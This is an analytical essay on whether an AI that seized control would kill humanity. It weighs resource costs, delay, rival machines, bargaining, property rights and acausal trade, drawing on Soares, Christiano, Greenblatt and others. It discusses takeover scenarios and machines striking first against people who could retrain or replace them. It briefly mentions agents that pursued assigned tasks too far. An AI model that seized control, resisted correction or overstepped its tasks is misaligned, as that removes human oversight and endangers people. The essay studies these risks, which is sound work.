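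Sunlight is the resource most clearly worth taking, though only once there is a swarm to catch it. Every 24 seconds, the Earth receives as much energy from sunlight as is stored chemically in all human bodies, and every day and a half it receives as much as is stored in the whole biosphere. The supply won't run out on any timescale that matters to people. A builder that had nearly enclosed the Sun could capture the Earth's share with a few more collectors of the kind it was already making, whereas leaving that light would mean steering the swarm around a gap. Soares's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on people's bodies being useful, because taking their sunlight would be enough for it to hold.

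Human atoms, as in the famous remark, are the weakest example of what an indifferent machine intelligence would take. It has an instrumental reason to take land and sunlight, but almost no reason to take human bodies.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

How much the machine would lose by sparing people depends on how they are to live. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) ranks three options by the resources they would use. Keeping people only as uploads, which are running computer emulations of particular people's brains, would use the least. Greenblatt guesses that this might take around a trillionth of the machine's resources, possibly less. Keeping living bodies in shelters would take more, even if the machine boiled the oceans outside. Preserving the Earth would take more again, but probably still under a billionth. He describes the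 notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so these figures are orders of magnitude at best.

Uploading is the option that takes the fewest resources, partly because it lets people keep so little of what they have now. Greenblatt counts it as death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. Anyone who thinks a copy of their brain would be somebody else would regard uploading as being killed.

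Yudkowsky calculates that sheltering everyone would take 800 gigawatts for their metabolism, at about 100 watts per person. Farming is inefficient, so growing their food under lamps would take about 2 × 10^14 watts, 250 times as much, although a superintelligence might find a way to make food directly from electricity and chemicals. Even with the lamps, the total is about half a trillionth of the Sun's output.

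A living Earth needs its 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or an artificial replacement, and protection from the swarm's heat. Keeping it also means that the planet's matter can't be used for building. The Earth has about 18 times the mass of Mercury and makes up roughly 0.2 per cent of the total mass of the Sun's planets. A builder that wanted matter and could get it only from the planets would give up much more by leaving the Earth intact than by letting sunlight reach it.

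Paul Christiano gave a similar range two years before Greenblatt, in a reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone would increase a machine's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

### A billionth of what?

Yudkowsky's figure for the Earth's share of sunlight, about half a billionth, matches Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures only by coincidence. Yudkowsky divides by the output of the Sun, while Greenblatt divides by all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, in this galaxy and others. Ord estimates that this includes about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars and a combined power of 4 × 10^46 watts, which is a hundred billion billion times the output of the Sun.

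| What people would need | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Share of all reachable starlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their metabolism alone | 8 × 10^11 W | 2 × 10^−15 | 2 × 10^−35 |
| Food grown under lamps | 2 × 10^14 W | 5 × 10^−13 | 5 × 10^−33 |
| All the Earth's present sunlight | 1.7 × 10^17 W | 4.5 × 10^−10 | 4 × 10^−30 |

In the last column, the light reaching a fully sunlit Earth is such a small share of the total that a billionth overestimates it by a factor of more than 10^20. Including matter doesn't change this conclusion, because the whole planet is less than one part in 10^26 of the mass of the reachable stars. Greenblatt's billionth must therefore account for something other than light and matter, which he identifies as the delay that sparing people would cause the machine.

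### Why delay costs most

According to the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space is speeding up. Light leaving the Earth today could never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. This boundary closes in as time passes, so a probe that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies. Ord puts the loss at about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of everything reachable.

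| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost, on Ord's lowest count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10^−14 | 23 million |
| 1 day | 5 × 10^−13 | 550 million |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10^−11 | 17 billion |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^−10 | 200 billion |
| 5 years | 10^−9 | 1 trillion |

On these figures, a machine that gave people the Sun and all its planets forever would lose as much as if it started expanding a sixth of a millisecond late. If sparing people delayed its expansion by a month, it would lose 17 billion stars. Christiano's range, from a trillionth to a billionth, corresponds to delays of two days to five years.

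How long the delay would be depends on how much industry the machine had to give up for people's sake, and when. Suppose that at some stage it did without a fraction s of the factories it would otherwise have had, because they would have overheated the climate or covered the farmland. If its industry doubles in a time τ, everything afterwards runs late by

D = τ log₂(1 / (1 − s))

If industry doubles every seven months, giving up a tenth of the factories sets it back about a month. That fits the published guesses. Christiano expected the delay to be nearer a month than a year, and Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Faster growth would shorten the delay. If industry doubled every week, giving up the same share would set it back only a day. Christiano thinks the delay would be hours or days on the view of people at MIRI, who expect very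 rapid progress.

This delay matters only if it holds up the first probes. A builder that moved its industry to Mercury early might lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth's surface alone. It might also have reason to wait. Ord (2020), writing about human civilisation in *The precipice*, argues that there is no cause to rush, because the relative loss is what matters, however large the number of galaxies sounds. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster, or the mission more likely to succeed, by just one part in five billion. A machine that cared about distant galaxies would have the same reason to spend extra months testing its designs, and it could spare people during those months without further loss.

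The estimate also depends on the standard cosmological model, which could be wrong. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating, the region the machine intelligence could reach might not shrink, and it might lose hardly anything by starting late.

#### When a short delay would be expensive

A much bigger uncertainty is how patient the machine would be. The loss of galaxies is proportionally tiny only if the machine values a result in ten billion years as highly as one tomorrow. If it instead valued results 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a mild discount by the standards of human investors, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it expected to achieve by nearly a thousandth. That is about fifty million times more than the loss from the galaxies. Greenblatt allows for this, and says that a small motive to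 spare people might not be enough if the machine lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount of just over a thousandth of 1 per cent a year would bring the loss to one part in a million.

A machine would also lose more by sparing people if it had rivals. If two machines were doubling their industry every seven months and racing to claim the same sunlight, one that paused for a month to save people would end up with about 47.5 per cent of it instead of half. It would lose a twentieth of its share, compared with less than a billionth for a patient machine with no rivals. Greenblatt treats such a race as an exception only if the machines can't agree to slow down, and they would all gain something from an agreement if each cared a little about people.

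The published figures of a trillionth to a billionth are therefore reasonable for a patient machine with no serious rival, but they could be far too low in other cases.

### What follows from a small price

Soares and Christiano are mostly answering different questions, despite the sharp tone of their disagreement. Soares limits his post to a machine that is truly indifferent, and he accepts that whether a machine would be indifferent needs a separate argument. Christiano objects that when the stakes are this small, whether it would be indifferent is the only question that matters.

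Both can be right in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where a machine takes something from the human region if the gain is greater than Δ, the most that the state of the region can matter to it. For a patient machine without rivals, the gain is perhaps a billionth of the total. If Δ is exactly zero, the machine takes the land and the light, and would do so even if the gain were a billion times smaller. But it leaves people alone if their survival makes up even two billionths of everything it wants.

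This is only partly reassuring, because a slight preference could go either way, as Christiano points out. A machine with a faint reason to want people gone would also give up almost nothing by acting on it.

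## Would it have other reasons to kill people?

A machine might also kill people because they could harm it, because they were in the way when it fought another machine, or because it had aims that concerned them. None of these reasons depends on human bodies being useful as fuel or material. Most are strongest for a machine far weaker than one that controls a star.

### People who could build another one

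The best-known reason, which Soares gives in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. That second machine might be a match for the first, even if humanity alone was not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than securing all the first machine's infrastructure against an unknown rival or monitoring people who were trying to evade surveillance.

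Christiano replied in the comments that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make it extremely unlikely that humanity would cause serious trouble. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, suggested in the same discussion that it could assign several superintelligent guards to each person. The guards could also look after the places where people lived, and he thought they would use little energy compared with what keeps a human body alive.

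A machine that controlled a star could easily power even ten guards for every living person. If each guard used a kilowatt, they would need 8.2 × 10^13 watts, or about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. But that is more than four times the power humanity uses today, so a machine that had only just taken over the Earth could not supply it. It would probably seize the chip factories and large data centres instead. That would work only while building a superintelligence took a lot of specialised hardware, which might not always be the case.

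A human-built rival would also become less dangerous as the first machine grew. Even if the rival seized all the power people use now, it would have only one part in twenty trillion of a type II machine's power, and the sunlight would already be taken. The first machine's own copies and successors might be a greater threat, because they would start with far more power.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that a machine with a strong enough advantage could ensure humanity's survival using a small share of its resources, even allowing for any danger people might pose later. But this doesn't quite answer Soares, because an indifferent machine would compare the resources needed to guard people with those needed to kill them, not with its total resources. Guarding people would use resources for as long as they existed, while killing them would use resources only once.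 Shulman's guards would therefore save people only if the machine had some reason, however slight, to prefer them alive.

### Killing to win or to stay in power

A machine that has not yet taken control has more urgent reasons to kill people. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that killing many people might help a takeover succeed, or help a machine that controlled only part of the world to keep it. He expects more deaths if the machine is less powerful, because a very powerful one could be almost sure of winning without them. Christiano adds that a weak system might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat. Failed takeovers could also kill many people. If there were many rogue systems, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass deaths.

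A very weak machine, though, would need people to run its power stations and make its chips. Greenblatt mentions that it might also spare people to keep human allies for a time. Its reason to kill people is therefore probably strongest at an intermediate stage, when it can keep itself running without them but can't yet ignore them. It might reach that stage without being a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that systems of human ability could defeat humanity if their numbers and resources quickly came to rival those of human civilisation.

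It is less obvious why the two sides would fight instead of making a deal. War destroys things that both sides want, so both should prefer a division that reflects their strength. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a reason to mislead the other, and neither can be sure that the other will keep an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies these reasons to countries racing to build superintelligence.

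*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this reasoning to people and AI with broadly human capabilities. Goldstein argues that both problems would be especially likely. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or interpret its workings, and the two sides would analyse the same information differently.

Agreements are harder to keep when one side is growing quickly. Suppose people and a machine dispute control of the world's industry, which is worth 100 a year to whoever has it. If they fight now, people have an 80 per cent chance of winning for good, and the war costs them 10. Over two years, fighting is worth 150 to them on average. If they make peace, by next year the machine would have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that cost it 10. It would then refuse any deal worth less than 85, leaving people with 15 at most. Even if the machine let people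 have everything in the first year, peace would be worth only 115 to them.

The machine could promise not to ask for more later, but nobody could enforce the promise. People would do better to attack at once, and a machine that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. The same problem arises in reverse if the machine expects its developers to retrain or replace it, because its own chances would then be shrinking. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that preventive wars, which a country starts to stop a rival from growing stronger, share a mechanism with pre-emptive attacks.

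The numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends on how fast power shifts and on people having a real chance of winning. A superintelligence that was certain to win would not need to strike early, although it would not need to bargain either.

### RAND's study of whether a machine could do it

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten human extinction, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try to or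 whether it could cause a lesser catastrophe.

After examining three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to the species, the team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. None of their scenarios could happen by accident. They found that a machine would need all four of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
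- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people after society began to collapse

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The study is good evidence against the idea that any hostile AI could easily wipe everyone out, but much weaker evidence about a machine that has already taken control. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* includes the objection that a machine would have no need to hurry once people had lost control, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. It would also have little left to hide. A machine with its own expanding industry could cause extinction without aiming to, by overheating the planet or blocking the sunlight while it pursued something else. The study's finding that extinction could not be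 an accident applies only to the three dangers the team studied.

### When a few days matter

Christiano thinks conflict between machines is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A machine at war, or racing to claim resources, might need land, power stations or factories immediately, and might not be able to slow down to protect the people who depended on them.

The value of speed depends on whose gain one counts. Suppose two machines are equally strong and growing equally fast, and one gets three days ahead, perhaps by clearing a city instead of building around it. Both keep growing until they have claimed everything within reach. The table shows how the leader's share depends on how quickly their industry doubles.

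| Industry doubles every | Leader's size compared with its rival | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.01 times | 50.2% |
| 1 month | 1.07 times | 51.7% |
| 1 week | 1.35 times | 57% |
| 1 day | 8 times | 89% |

Two rival machines together gain almost nothing when one gets ahead, because the leader's gain is the other's loss. If both started expanding into space three days later, they would together lose only about one part in 600 billion of the galaxies they could reach. But if their industry doubled every week, a three-day lead would be worth about 7 per cent of everything to the machine that had it. In a war the lead could be worth more, because the side ahead might destroy the other before it catches up.

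*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) warns that intense conflicts among superintelligences could make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. This could happen even if the machines did not want to harm people.

Rival machines might avoid the race by making a deal. One commenter on Soares's post argued that several machines could agree to divide the universe between them and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another replied that coordination is hard for anyone, and that it isn't clear why machines would find it easier to agree with each other than with people. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests they might find it easier because they might develop ways to prove that they will keep a commitment, such as tools that let others inspect their workings. People can't open their minds to such inspection, so the machines might trust each other more than they trusted humans.

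If the machines made a deal with each other, they would not need to hurry, but the deal might not give people any power. A third commenter compared the machines to the European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still conquered much of the world.

Taking people's resources would help a competing machine most while the fighting was still on Earth, where people occupy much of the useful land. If two machines were still competing once each held half of the Sun's output, taking the Earth's sunlight as well would give one of them an advantage of only about one part in a billion. People could still die if a battle damaged the planet or the equipment that kept it habitable.

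### Aims that concern the Earth or its people

Impatience would push a machine towards the nearest land and factories, but as Greenblatt points out, it also makes a takeover less attractive. If a machine valued a result half as much for each year it had to wait, a takeover that took two years would be worth only a quarter as much to it at the start as an immediate one. The machine might prefer a smaller offer from people that it could have straight away. Impatience therefore seems most dangerous in a machine that can take over quickly and has not yet built much of its own.

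Other aims would not become safer as the machine grew. Christiano suggests that a machine might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Asteroids would then be no substitute, however many there were, and sparing the planet might mean giving up nearly everything the machine wanted.

The machine might also have aims about people. Much of what a system learns in training concerns human behaviour and reactions, so its goals could involve them in some distorted form. A machine that had learned to seek approval might alter everyone's brain to make them approve of it, which Greenblatt counts as death if it happens without consent. One reader of his notes expected a machine with half-learned human goals to run crude simulations of people who praised it all day. A machine could also dislike humans. In these cases people themselves would be the target, and more power would only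 make it easier for the machine to act on its aims.

Greenblatt thinks the machine is unlikely to have an active motive to kill people, though the chance is not negligible. He expects that a machine that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones that don't concern anything as specific as the condition of the people alive now. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that the machine reflects on its goals before it acts.

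John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt's notes, doubts that a rogue machine would be so rational. He says that when present AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or knowingly malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might decide to kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. Levin is right that a calculation about distant galaxies is little help in predicting what a machine would do if it doesn't act on such calculations. But his account of present systems is too general. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the agents mostly seem to have pursued their assigned tasks too far. It is also unclear whether a machine could stay badly confused for long and still build a swarm.

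### Does the danger pass?

These reasons weaken as a machine approaches type II, except for aims directed at the Earth or its people. Most of the danger may therefore fall in the transition, when the machine can manage without people but they could still affect it.

The power needed to guard people gives a rough idea of how long that could take. Suppose a machine starts with all the power humanity uses now. After about twelve doublings, ten one-kilowatt guards for every person would use only a thousandth of its supply. Those doublings would take seven years at the average pace of the Mercury plan, or three months if industry doubled every week.

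Levin argues that people would resist desperately if a machine's industry were destroying their habitat, and that they would either defeat the machine early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He therefore expects that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison adds little, because the pattern in air crashes comes from the forces of impact. His point about resistance is more convincing, and it means that people might all be dead before the machine had grown enough that sparing them would take only a small share of its resources. But a sufficiently capable machine might disarm people without killing them, and some of the harm could come too slowly or too quickly for them to organise against it.

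All this assumes that the transition takes long enough to matter. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. One commenter on his post set out the reasoning behind such views. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts, so computers as efficient as his brain could run a million minds like his for about $1,000 an hour. The first system able to improve itself would have a lot of room to improve, and each improvement would help it make the next. The commenter doubted the last step, that such a system would act as a single agent rather than as many competing ones that copied each other's successes.

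Others in the discussion expected a slower change. One said that more intelligence would not immediately supply things such as robots, materials, energy and cooling. He added that the system would have its own alignment problem, since it would have to make sure its improved versions kept its goals. Another used an economic model to estimate that AI would take a little over three years to go from doing 20 per cent of AI research to doing all of it, and then about six months to approach the limits of what existing supercomputers could support. He took the second figure much less seriously than the first. These estimates date from 2023 and concern thinking, not mining or construction. A change over months or years would leave time for several competing machines to appear.

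If one system did become dominant within days, it would not have to fight a long war with other machines or race against them. The takeover might still be lethal, especially if the system could move so fast only by disregarding human lives. The system would also not yet control the Sun. It would still have to build its factories, and until then it would share the Earth with people and have only a little more power than humanity has now.

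## Could people, or anyone else, pay it to spare them?

A machine that still had to share the Earth with people might pay them for their help, and some economists think people could still sell their labour even if machines did every job better. People might also live on what they own, or someone else might pay to keep them alive. Keeping people alive might take only about a billionth of the resources of a patient machine without rivals, so even a weak bargaining position could be enough.

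### Hot dogs and comparative advantage

The hope that people could trade their work for survival comes from comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In posts that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky explains it with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
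|---|---|---|
| Ten hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Fifteen buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods, because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, but Sylvania could make only 1.5. When they swap two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than if it made the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time.

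Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic of trade between Freedonia and Sylvania, but objects that it takes the Sylvanians' existence for granted, and so does not show that a superintelligence in Freedonia's position would spare people in Sylvania's. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but it would do better to take Sylvania's fields if farming them itself saved three. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

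People would also have to offer the machine a better deal than it could get elsewhere, not just something useful. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault's fortune, offering the machine something in exchange for the Earth's sunlight would be like selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77, but he would still buy it for less from a shop.

### Horses and ants

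Horses show what can happen to workers who no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could pull a cart as well in 1960 as in 1915, but the work no longer paid for its hay and pasture. Soares uses the same example in *But why would the AI kill us?* and adds that a capable machine would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange the person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needed no payment. The atoms are again the weak part of the argument, and upkeep matters more because the drone might do the same work on much less energy than a person's food takes.

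But horses never owned the pasture, and they couldn't negotiate or refuse to work, so the comparison is a better guide to human wages than to human property.

People who expect machines to take instead of trade often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) thinks this is mainly because we can't talk to them, and a machine could talk to us. She calls the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want and that we could just take it if they did, broadly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, mend small cracks and chase other insects off crops, and people would happily give them sugar in return. Ants could also agree to stay out of kitchens. We couldn't just take these services, because the ants would have to perform them.

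This is a good reply to the idea that the strong never trade with the weak, but it is less help to people who take a lot of resources to keep. Anyone who invented a cheap pipe-cleaning robot would stop buying sugar for the ants, however well they could communicate. An agreement with ants to stay out of the kitchen would also reward them for not causing trouble, and people could offer a machine something similar by promising not to resist it. That promise might be valuable during a takeover, but not once people could no longer do any harm.

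### Wages when computing power is scarce

The best argument that people could still earn wages, even if they were no better than machines at anything, comes from the economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone he could hire still employs a secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals. Computing power is limited too. If the most valuable work always uses up the available chips, it makes sense to leave the less valuable jobs to people. Those jobs could even pay well, because giving them to machines would take chips away from more valuable work.

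When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had only said jobs for everyone were possible, though many readers had taken this as a promise. He also accepts that his argument fails if people and machines need the same scarce things, such as farmland or electricity.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more exact result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, computing power can do all economically valuable work, and its supply keeps growing. Machines take over every kind of work that growth depends on, though people may keep some of the rest. A worker's wage then approaches the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. Wages do not have to fall, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero because computing power grows while the number of workers barely does.

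In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, the programmer Steve Newman replied to Smith that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI becomes this capable. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the narrower objection that comparative advantage doesn't determine how high wages are or who gets the gains. People could keep an advantage in a few remaining tasks while their pay collapsed and the owners of capital became richer.

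### What a worker's food costs

A rough calculation in watts makes it possible to compare Restrepo's wage with the price of staying alive. Since crops store only about 1 per cent of the light they receive, feeding a 100-watt body takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight, which is what falls on 54 square metres of average land. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that light into electricity would produce 2,000 watts. A machine that leaves the land to feed a worker therefore gives up 2,000 watts. (Real farming is much less efficient. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, some of it for animal feed and fuel.)

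Someone who works 40 hours a week is working a little under a quarter of the time, so to earn 2,000 watts round the clock, they would have to replace a computer that draws 8,400 watts during working hours. The table gives the wage a worker would earn by replacing computers of different sizes, if electricity is the computers' only cost.

| Computer that could do the job | Power while working | Wage, averaged over the week | Share of the worker's food it buys |
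|---|---|---|---|
| One as efficient as a human brain | 20 W | 4.8 W | 0.24% |
| One present-day AI chip with its cooling | 1,000 W | 240 W | 12% |
| One that uses just enough for the worker to break even | 8,400 W | 2,000 W | 100% |
| A full rack of AI chips | 100,000 W | 24,000 W | 1,200% |

A job that took a whole rack of chips would support a human worker comfortably. But because computers become more efficient while human bodies don't, most jobs would move up the table over time.

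Smith's argument could apply for a while. If chips were so scarce that one rented for twenty times the price of its electricity, the wage in the second row would rise to 4,800 watts, more than twice what the food costs. But high rents give the builder a reason to make more chips. In an industry that doubles every few months, the shortage would probably not last, and the wage would then fall towards the price of the electricity.

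Better farming would not close the gap at the top of the table. Even if a machine could turn electricity into food without loss, the body would need 100 watts, about twenty times the wage of someone whom a computer as efficient as a brain could replace. Manual work would pay little better. A fit person can keep up about 75 watts of mechanical work, which an electric motor can do on less than 100 watts.

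People on these wages would starve only once machines wanted the farmland. Until then, a machine would lose little by leaving the fields alone. Once it wanted everything, people could not earn enough to buy the Earth's sunlight. At the wage in the first row, all 8.2 billion people together would earn about a millionth of the electricity that panels could make from that light.

### Living on property

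People would not have to earn their food if they owned the land it grew on. An equal share of the world's land would be about 18,000 square metres per person. Solar panels on that much average land would produce about 670 kilowatts, more than 300 times what the owner's food requires, so the owner could rent nearly all of it to machines and live very well on the rest. But land is not shared equally, and billions of people who have almost no land or investments would need support from taxes, gifts or relatives.

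Much smaller holdings would be enough once a swarm existed. If people jointly owned a millionth of it, they would have more than 2,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and could easily buy the Earth's share of sunlight from whoever ran the rest of the swarm. The difficulty is getting the machines to respect their ownership.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They see this as a way to avoid the war Goldstein fears, in which each side has reason to strike first because it can't trust the other's promises. Courts can enforce small contracts, even though nobody could enforce a single grand treaty between humans and AI systems. The prospect of many more contracts also gives each side something to lose from a war.

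*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system is unlikely to have anything like human honour. It also argues that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to keep a promise, such as one to spare people in return for payment.

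The two positions can be reconciled. Salib and Goldstein's proposal seems useful while people and machines can still hurt each other, which may be when the danger of killing is greatest. It offers much less protection from a machine that no court could restrain, unless rules made early somehow outlast the balance of power that supported them.

Human property rights might survive if there were many machines and all of them depended on property law, because taking human property would set a precedent that could worry every other owner. The economist Robin Hanson expects something like this, with people retiring peacefully on what they own. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why he was so confident. The doubt is reasonable, since a legal system can protect some owners and exclude others, as the European powers did when they recognised each other's titles to land they had taken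 from its inhabitants. Machines could easily tell humans from machines, so taking from humans need not threaten machine owners.

#### Payment before release

People have more to bargain with before a takeover, because they can still decide whether to switch a system on. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) considers offering that power in a trade. Developers release a machine that wants paperclips in exchange for its promise to give them half of the universe. They can't really read its mind, but they put the chance that it will keep the promise at 50 per cent. Their expected share is then a quarter of the universe, which looks better than waiting for a competitor to release something worse.

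Soares objects that the developers would have made the same guess if the machine meant to cheat. The machine therefore gains nothing by keeping its promise, and it ends up with twice as much if it breaks it. The bargain works only if the developers would have refused to release a machine that meant to cheat, which would require them to understand how it would make decisions far in the future. They would also need to specify what they wanted done with their half. Soares thinks anyone who could do all this could build an aligned machine instead.

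This seems right about a single enormous promise. With smaller deals, developers could check each one and stop cooperating if the machine failed to deliver, but that would give them no leverage over a machine that no longer needed them.

### Priced out without a decision to kill

Even machines that obeyed the law could leave people with nothing to live on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden takeover or a decision to kill anyone. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems take over these roles, that dependence weakens. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies have more money to spend on influencing it. Each change makes the others harder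 to reverse.

Suppose a retired couple has an income ten times their food bill. Their income grows by 10 per cent a year, but machines keep bidding for land and energy, so the price of food grows by 20 per cent a year. After about 26 years the couple can't afford to eat, even though everyone has obeyed the law and no machine has set out to harm them.

People who owned farmland would escape this, because their land would rise in value too. Governments could protect everyone else by reserving land for food or taxing the machines. That would take only a small part of a fast-growing economy, so human voters could avoid the squeeze as long as they still controlled the government. Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that voters may lose that control gradually, before prices become unbearable. That loss would be slow compared with an industry that doubles every seven months, and it seems more likely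 if AI improves over decades than if one system quickly becomes dominant.

### Selling people to aliens

Soares suggests that before killing people, a machine might scan their brains and keep the records in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. Kind aliens might then run the records as uploads and give them somewhere to live. He finds this plausible, but warns that aliens may not be kind and that the buyers might want people for purposes that would seem very strange to us.

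The machine would have to wait a long time for payment from another civilisation. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) reasons that if expanding civilisations were common, one would already have taken the Earth, so the nearest is probably at least 100 million light years away. Even if the machine and that civilisation expanded towards each other at close to the speed of light, they would not meet for 50 million years.

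Records would be much easier to keep for that long than living people, because they need no food or sunlight. Nobody knows whether a petabyte (a million gigabytes) is enough to describe a brain, but if it is, a copy of everyone alive would fit in about 40 tonnes of DNA at densities laboratories have already reached. A machine that expected to meet buyers would therefore have a reason to preserve information about people, but it would have a reason to preserve the people themselves only if the buyers would pay much more for them.

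### Trade without contact

In a stranger proposal, agents that the machine could never meet would offer it something in return for sparing people. This would be acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, shows how a prediction can make one party's action depend on another's choice, as a contract would. Before you choose, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicts that you will take only the second box.

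If the predictor is right with probability p, taking only the second box earns $1,000,000 × p on average. Taking both earns $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 behind therefore pays if p is above 0.5005, so the predictor has to be only slightly better than a coin. (Some decision theorists would take both boxes anyway, because the choice can't change what is in them.)

Soares accepts this kind of reasoning but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. If someone had filled both boxes without trying to predict anything, his ideal agent would take both. The agent cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and it feels no fellowship with other agents that reason the same way. A paperclip machine would spare people for the sake of a distant trading partner only if the partner would give it paperclips in return and whether it received them depended on what it did.

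#### An offer from a luckier civilisation

Matolcsi sets out an offer meant to satisfy both conditions:

1. Somewhere, a human civilisation solves the alignment problem and comes to control a large part of its universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence. They are so convincing that a young machine can't tell them from reality. If computer simulations aren't good enough, the civilisation uses real planets under a false sky.
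3. When a machine takes over in a simulation, the civilisation watches. The machine passes the test if it stops other dangerous AI, does not harm people, and rewrites itself so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.
4. A machine that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. One that fails gets a computer to run on, at most.
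5. A machine that has taken over a real Earth can't tell whether it is being tested, so it has to consider both possibilities.

Let q be the probability the machine gives to being in a simulation of this kind. Sparing people costs it one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if it is not. It gains on average if

10q > 1 − q

which means that q has to be more than one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Once it has rewritten itself, it is free to conquer the rest of the universe.

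The machine's main loss from sparing people might be a delay rather than a planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe. This is higher than Ord's figure because it allows for aliens expanding towards us. Matolcsi thinks people would willingly set aside one part in ten million, which is again ten times the loss, so the threshold stays at one in eleven.

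Soares had earlier dismissed weaker versions of the idea. In one, people ask for half of the universe and promise to pay simulated machines 1 per cent of it. A paperclip machine would refuse, because it gets everything by refusing and only 51 per cent by agreeing. He also argued that a sensible agent would ignore any plan to punish simulated machines, because agents that give in to threats attract more threats. Matolcsi agrees with both points, but under his offer people would ask for very little, pay more than they ask for, and give the machines that fail somewhere to run.

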